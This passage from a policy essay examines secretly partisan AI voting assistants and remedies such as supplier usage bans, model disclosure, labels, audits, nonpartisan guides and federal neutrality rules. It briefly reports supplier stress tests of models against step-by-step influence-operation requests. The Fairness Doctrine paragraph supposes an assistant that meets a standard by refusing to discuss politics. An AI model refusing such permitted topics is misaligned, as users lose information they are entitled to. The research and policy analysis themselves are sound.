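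Stone's safeguard doesn't work under these conditions. It depended on a slanted dispatch being bound to reach editors who would object to it, while an assistant's slanted answer may reach only one person, who may like the slant. Grok's public replies on X are an exception. Tests like The Washington Post's show how an assistant tends to answer the testers' questions, but not what it told a particular voter.

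When a newspaper slanted an AP report, readers could still find the original in other papers. They can also still find the original of a Wikipedia article that Grokipedia has rewritten. But a deployer gives an AI model its instructions before the model writes anything, so there is no neutral original to compare with the answer.

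## Ways to protect the reputation and what they cost

Users can't protect the reputation by themselves, because most answers are private and there is no neutral version to compare them with. Model suppliers, legislatures, auditors and nonprofits could each help. A secretly partisan app needs a model to run on and users who don't know who is behind it, and most proposals try either to cut off its access to models or to tell users who is behind it.

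### Suppliers' bans on campaign use

A supplier can act earliest, by refusing to let campaigns use its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had different rules for the 2026 midterms.

OpenAI's rules on political campaigning were the strictest. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. The ban covers public-facing campaign chatbots and applies to all users, not just official campaigns. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's products to write internal memos, analyse data or draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which OpenAI updated two weeks before the vote, repeats the ban and rules out political advertising on its platform.

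Anthropic used to be about as strict and told customers not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), this rule also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with narrower rules against deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters, and those rules applied on election day, November 3.

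Anthropic's next revision took effect nine days later. It drops the ban on personalised campaign targeting, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. But the *Usage Policy* now explicitly forbids customers to conceal who sponsors a political message, or to seed the sources that AI systems use "with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence", which describes lookalike news sites such as the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited fabricated news sites but had scattered the restrictions across several sections. The rule binds only people who use Claude, so a publisher can avoid it by writing the articles with another tool.

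Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention campaigning. It bans deception in general, including misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes".

| Use of the model | OpenAI | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that names its sponsor | Banned | Apparently allowed, if it discloses that it is an AI | Apparently allowed |
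| Campaign's voting guide that hides its sponsor | Banned | Banned | Covered only by the general ban on deception |
| Network of fake local news sites | Banned | Banned explicitly | Covered only by the general ban on deception |

A campaign that one supplier turns away can therefore try another. Smaller suppliers' policies differ too. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI has no clear election policy.

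Some evidence suggests that the companies enforce their rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In April, Anthropic tested two models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Both models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried step by step to set up an influence operation, the models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. Anthropic also found that about 0.002% of US conversations on Claude.ai broke its election rules.

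None of this shows that suppliers can catch a rigged voting guide. Such an app would use the developer interface, not Claude.ai, and voters would send it ordinary questions. The violation would be in the system prompt or in who owns the app. OpenAI cut off Dean.Bot's maker only after a newspaper pointed out the ban.

Bans also affect honest campaigns most, because a supplier can easily find a chatbot that names its candidate but may never notice one that calls itself an independent guide. Anthropic avoids this problem by banning concealment. OpenAI could answer that naming a sponsor isn't enough, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests. OpenAI's rule therefore protects more of the reputation, but it also denies campaigns a legitimate tool and sends them to suppliers with looser rules.

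### Naming the underlying model

A voter who discovers that an app is rigged can complain to the company that supplied its AI model only if she knows which company that is. The three companies' policies don't require deployers to tell her. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but says they don't have to disclose that they use Claude.

A supplier or a legislature could require deployers to name the model. Reporters and researchers would then know which company could cut off a rigged app. The supplier would also have more reason to look for such apps, because any of them could damage its name. In Nocke and Strausz's model, a shared name disciplines the player that operates in every market.

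Naming the model behind a dishonest app can also make people distrust honest apps built on it. Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure when they think other algorithms resemble it, and apps that share a model would resemble each other very closely.

The example of ten deployers shows how this could backfire. Turning partisan gains a deployer 30 and, if someone exposes it, destroys 100. Suppose the chance of exposure is 20% when nobody knows which model the deployer uses, and the offender bears half of the damage. Its expected loss is then 10. Suppose that naming the model raises the chance of exposure to 60%, but the public also blames the model, so the offender bears only a quarter of the damage. Its expected loss rises to 15, which is still less than the 30 it gains. Everyone else's combined expected loss rises from 10 to 45.

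These numbers are invented, but they show that naming works only if the supplier acts on the information, preferably before there is a scandal. A less public rule might work better. Each app could carry a code that lets its supplier identify the deployer, and anyone who suspected the app could send the code to an election office, which would forward it to the supplier. The office would need the power to publish the names of suppliers that ignored complaints.

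### Labels for sponsor and slant

Labels are meant to correct a reader's expectations just before she reads the answer. The evidence on labels is better than the evidence on bans, and it suggests that what a label says matters a great deal. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling the chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence, but disclosing its instructions did. The disclosures that Anthropic requires, and that California and North Dakota require of campaign assistants, mostly just say that AI is involved.

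A more useful label might read: "This assistant works for the Smith campaign, which has told it to argue for Smith and given it no material about her opponent." A deployer could disclose its political instructions this way without publishing the rest of its system prompt.

Requiring an app to disclose who paid for it and what instructions it received is much easier than requiring it to label its political slant. A court could establish the payment and the instructions as facts, but whether the answers lean left is a judgment. Elon Musk would be unlikely to accept a label calling Grok conservative, and few Republicans would accept one calling it neutral. A legal requirement should therefore probably cover only the sponsor, the instructions and the choice of sources.

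Labels can also make unlabelled products look better than they are. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers thought the false headlines without them were more accurate. If most campaign chatbots carried a label, one that illegally left it off could seem more neutral than it does now. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified by fact-checkers, which suggests that honest assistants may need a label of their own.

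### Public tests and certification

Certification would label honest assistants so that users could more easily tell them from rigged ones. Honest deployers would then lose less when a rigged assistant was exposed.

The companies already test themselves for bias, and Anthropic has published its method and data so that others can repeat the test. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall proposes that outside organisations also maintain shared tests, certify companies' methods and verify what the companies say about their models. A certifier would check whether a company is clear about when its model takes a position and when it sets out several. It wouldn't rule on which positions are correct, because Hall doesn't want experts to impose a single view of what counts as evidence.

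Outsiders can run shared tests. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, put the same kinds of questions to the default models of six developers. For each of ten states, it asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial ones about disputed claims, in English and Spanish, for a total of 400 prompts per model. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and found that they directed people to authoritative election information less than half the time. Both projects mainly tested information about voting, but an auditor could test for slant in the same way.

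To show with 95% confidence that an assistant fails less than 2% of the time, an auditor needs 149 question pairs without a failure. The result would cover only one version of the model with one set of instructions, and companies change both often, so it would soon be out of date. A campaign could also slant only the answers about its own electoral race. The auditor would have to come back unannounced, with new questions about particular races. These repeat audits cost money, and if the companies pay for them, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

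More fundamentally, people disagree about what the certificate should measure. Europeans have used voting advice applications, which match voters to parties with a questionnaire, since the late 1980s. Yet *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* reports that there is still no common standard for judging their accuracy. A single pass mark for assistants would hide the same disagreement. Gemini did best when The Washington Post checked whether short answers gave both sides, while Claude does well when tested on whether it helps each side equally.

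A certifier could publish separate results for equal treatment, approval by both sides and factual accuracy. Journalists would read them even if most voters didn't, and an app store might check them when deciding whether to list a new voting guide. Certification would help most with unfamiliar apps, since people have little else to judge them by.

### Assistants run by nonpartisan bodies

Another way to help voters is to offer an assistant whose owner supports no candidate. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a guide that answers questions using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections. Choosing the sources in advance keeps lookalike news sites out of its answers.

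The researchers tested the guide during the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, and registered their plan in advance. Some participants used the guide, while a comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. People who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the comparison group, they were more likely to say they would vote, were less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

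The better match between voters and candidates is the most impressive result, because it doesn't depend on whether people liked the guide. But because the comparison group used many different sources, the trial can't show which feature of the guide was responsible. It might have been Ballotpedia's data or just having a chatbot explain the ballot. High fairness ratings don't prove that the guide was fair, just as they wouldn't for ChatGPT. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a summary of the research, emphasises the need for transparency and independent evaluation.

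Stanford's team plans to study this with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant answers questions about a voter's actual ballot. They will compare the assistant with the leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each answers.

In a second trial with a cleaner comparison, *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide or a traditional digital version of the guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions about the ballot measures. They found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, which is reassuring for a tool that is supposed to be neutral.

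For some purposes, a fixed article may work nearly as well as a chatbot, and it costs less. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, had 5,432 registered voters either read an article or talk to a chatbot. Some got refutations of false rumours about election fraud, and the rest got material on other subjects. The refutations reduced belief in the rumours about equally in both forms, but only a tenth of participants got an article, so the study could have missed a small difference. A fixed article also has the advantage that everyone can check the same text.

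Fixed sources matter because a model can give strange advice when it draws on others. Stanford's institute for international studies, FSI, reports that Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five models which party to support in a Japanese election. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, which the researchers attribute to the information the models could access. But fixed sources don't guarantee balance, because someone has to choose them.

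Whoever chose them would have real influence. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites an analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users of voting advice applications, that found significant effects on turnout and on how people voted. In experiments during Britain's 2024 election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that such a tool shifted people's party preferences towards its advice. Partisans therefore have reason to capture a nonpartisan guide, as nationalist administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia. The guide's owner would need rules like those that protect Reuters from a single controlling interest.

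The people who know least about politics are the least likely to use voter guides. General assistants could solve that problem by using a nonpartisan body's data in their answers. OpenAI has built information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, into ChatGPT, and Anthropic shows banners that link to the nonprofit's voter site. So far these arrangements cover deadlines, polling places and similar details. Adding candidates' positions would be more useful but far more contentious.

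### Government standards

Governments can set a neutrality standard for the AI they buy. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

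In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, told agencies how to apply the order. At a minimum, they must obtain the supplier's usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask about system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their procedures. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a standard clause that included the neutrality requirement. The draft would also have overridden some of the suppliers' own policies by barring AI systems from refusing work because of them.

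There is a reasonable case for this approach. Taxpayers of both parties pay for these systems, and a large customer can demand documents that no voter could get. The order also exempts visible judgments, so it is partly a rule against the concealment that makes a partisan assistant harmful.

But the government is a party to the dispute it is judging. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. It gives no example from the right. The two parties disagree about how far systemic racism explains differences in income or health, so an order that treats the concept as a distortion favors one side. A Democratic president could issue the same order with a different list. Officials can also use neutrality to seek favorable treatment for a politician, as Missouri's attorney general did when he cited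 it to demand better rankings for Trump.

The order's defenders can reply that it applies only to purchases and that the guidance asks mainly for paperwork, which makes it much milder than a law on what chatbots may say to the public. However, companies sell closely related models to everyone, and a company that feared losing federal contracts might change all its models. *AI's Political Architecture* criticizes the administration for not having explained at the time how to measure bias or avoid censorship. The December guidance still leaves most of the measuring to suppliers and agencies. The Washington Post's test of OpenAI's model found little sign that the order has made consumer assistants more balanced.

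From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcast stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy. An AI assistant could likewise satisfy an official standard by refusing to talk about politics, but its users would learn less from it. The case for the doctrine also relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and the number of AI models has no comparable limit.

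### The case for openly partisan assistants

The measures so far assume that people should be able to expect a neutral assistant. A rival view is that they shouldn't expect this. Americans once got most of their news from papers that supported a party, and readers knew this. If a partisan newspaper is legitimate, it is hard to see why a partisan assistant isn't.

On this view, the belief in neutrality is the danger. A campaign gains from posing as a neutral voting guide only because people believe neutral guides exist. If everyone assumed that every assistant had a side, campaigns would have no trust to exploit, and nobody would need to guard against such exploitation. The companies' own politics would also matter less, because users would choose an assistant knowing its side, as they do with a magazine.

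An openly conservative assistant such as GIPPR deceives nobody, but allowing openly partisan assistants doesn't require anyone to give up on neutral ones. Newspapers with declared party allegiances existed alongside the Associated Press for decades.

If voters expected no assistant to be neutral, they would also lose useful information. In the housing-plan example, honest apps are right 80% of the time and rigged ones always say yes. If one app in ten is rigged and the voter believes whichever app she picks, she will be right 77% of the time. If half are rigged, she will be right 65% of the time. If she ignores them all, she can only guess, and will be right 50% of the time.

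The example leaves out a point in the rival view's favor, which is that rigged apps all push voters the same way. Honest apps wrongly endorse an unworkable plan 20% of the time, but with one app in ten rigged, the overall rate is 28%. Those eight points could decide a close election, even though each voter is better off listening. Universal suspicion would prevent that if anyone could bring it about, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a mild warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral had no detectable effect. A campaign to make the public expect bias might leave most people as trusting as before, without the rules that now give them some protection.

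Partisan newspapers were also easier for opponents to check than partisan assistants would be. A Democrat could buy the Republican paper and read the same words as its subscribers.

### Models that anyone can download

Suppliers' rules are hard to enforce against a campaign that has downloaded its model, because enforcement depends on control of the servers. Bernard notes that Llama's terms prohibit creating disinformation, but Meta can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and it could sue only if it found out about the violation.

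The bans still help. Many campaigns would rather rent a model than run one, and Delphi disabled the open-source version of Dean.Bot too. But the most determined deceivers are the most likely to use a downloaded model. Measures that apply to the finished product still work against them. A state can require any campaign assistant to disclose its sponsor, an auditor can test any public app, and an app store can refuse to list one. A legislature that wanted to protect voters would therefore do better to regulate the app's output than the choice of model.

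### Ostrom's conditions

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals without ruining them, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. The table applies five of them to assistants.

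| Condition | What exists for assistants | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Customers of hosted models have accounts and accept rules | Users of downloaded models and publishers of lookalike sites accept none |
| A say for the people the rules affect | Some companies consult outside groups | Suppliers write the rules and can change them alone |
| Monitoring | Suppliers watch for misuse of their own models | Outsiders can't see most answers, and nobody watches downloaded models |
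| Graduated penalties | A supplier can warn a customer before cutting it off | No penalty follows the customer to another supplier |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | Customers can complain to the supplier | No independent body decides whether a ban was fair |

Clear membership is the condition that assistants are furthest from meeting. The villagers of Törbel knew who had the right to use the pasture, but anyone can benefit from the belief that assistants are neutral. The publisher of the Kalamazoo Beacon benefited without running an assistant. A campaign also lacks the stake that Ostrom's communities had in their resource, which they depended on for a living and expected their children to depend on too.

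Monitoring is only partly in place. Companies look for misuse, and Google combines automated systems with human review. But in the places Ostrom studied, the monitors were usually the users themselves or people who answered to them. A farmer waiting for water could see whether the farmer ahead of him had taken too long. Users of AI assistants can't watch one another's deployments, and a supplier that finds a violation has little reason to publicise it.

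The penalties look better, at least as written. Ostrom found that a first offence often brought only a small fine, which reminded people of the rule without driving them out. Anthropic can warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate its access. According to Rijo, the November revision added the warnings and limits, but it also lets the company act on suspicion alone. A campaign could lose its chatbot over a mistake a week before an election and have no independent body to appeal to.

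Suppliers could make the penalties more effective by sharing a list of deployers they had cut off for political deception, so that an offender couldn't just move to a competitor. Mistakes would then do more harm, since one wrong entry could shut a candidate out of every hosted model. Suppliers would also need a joint panel, with members both parties accepted, to hear appeals within days.
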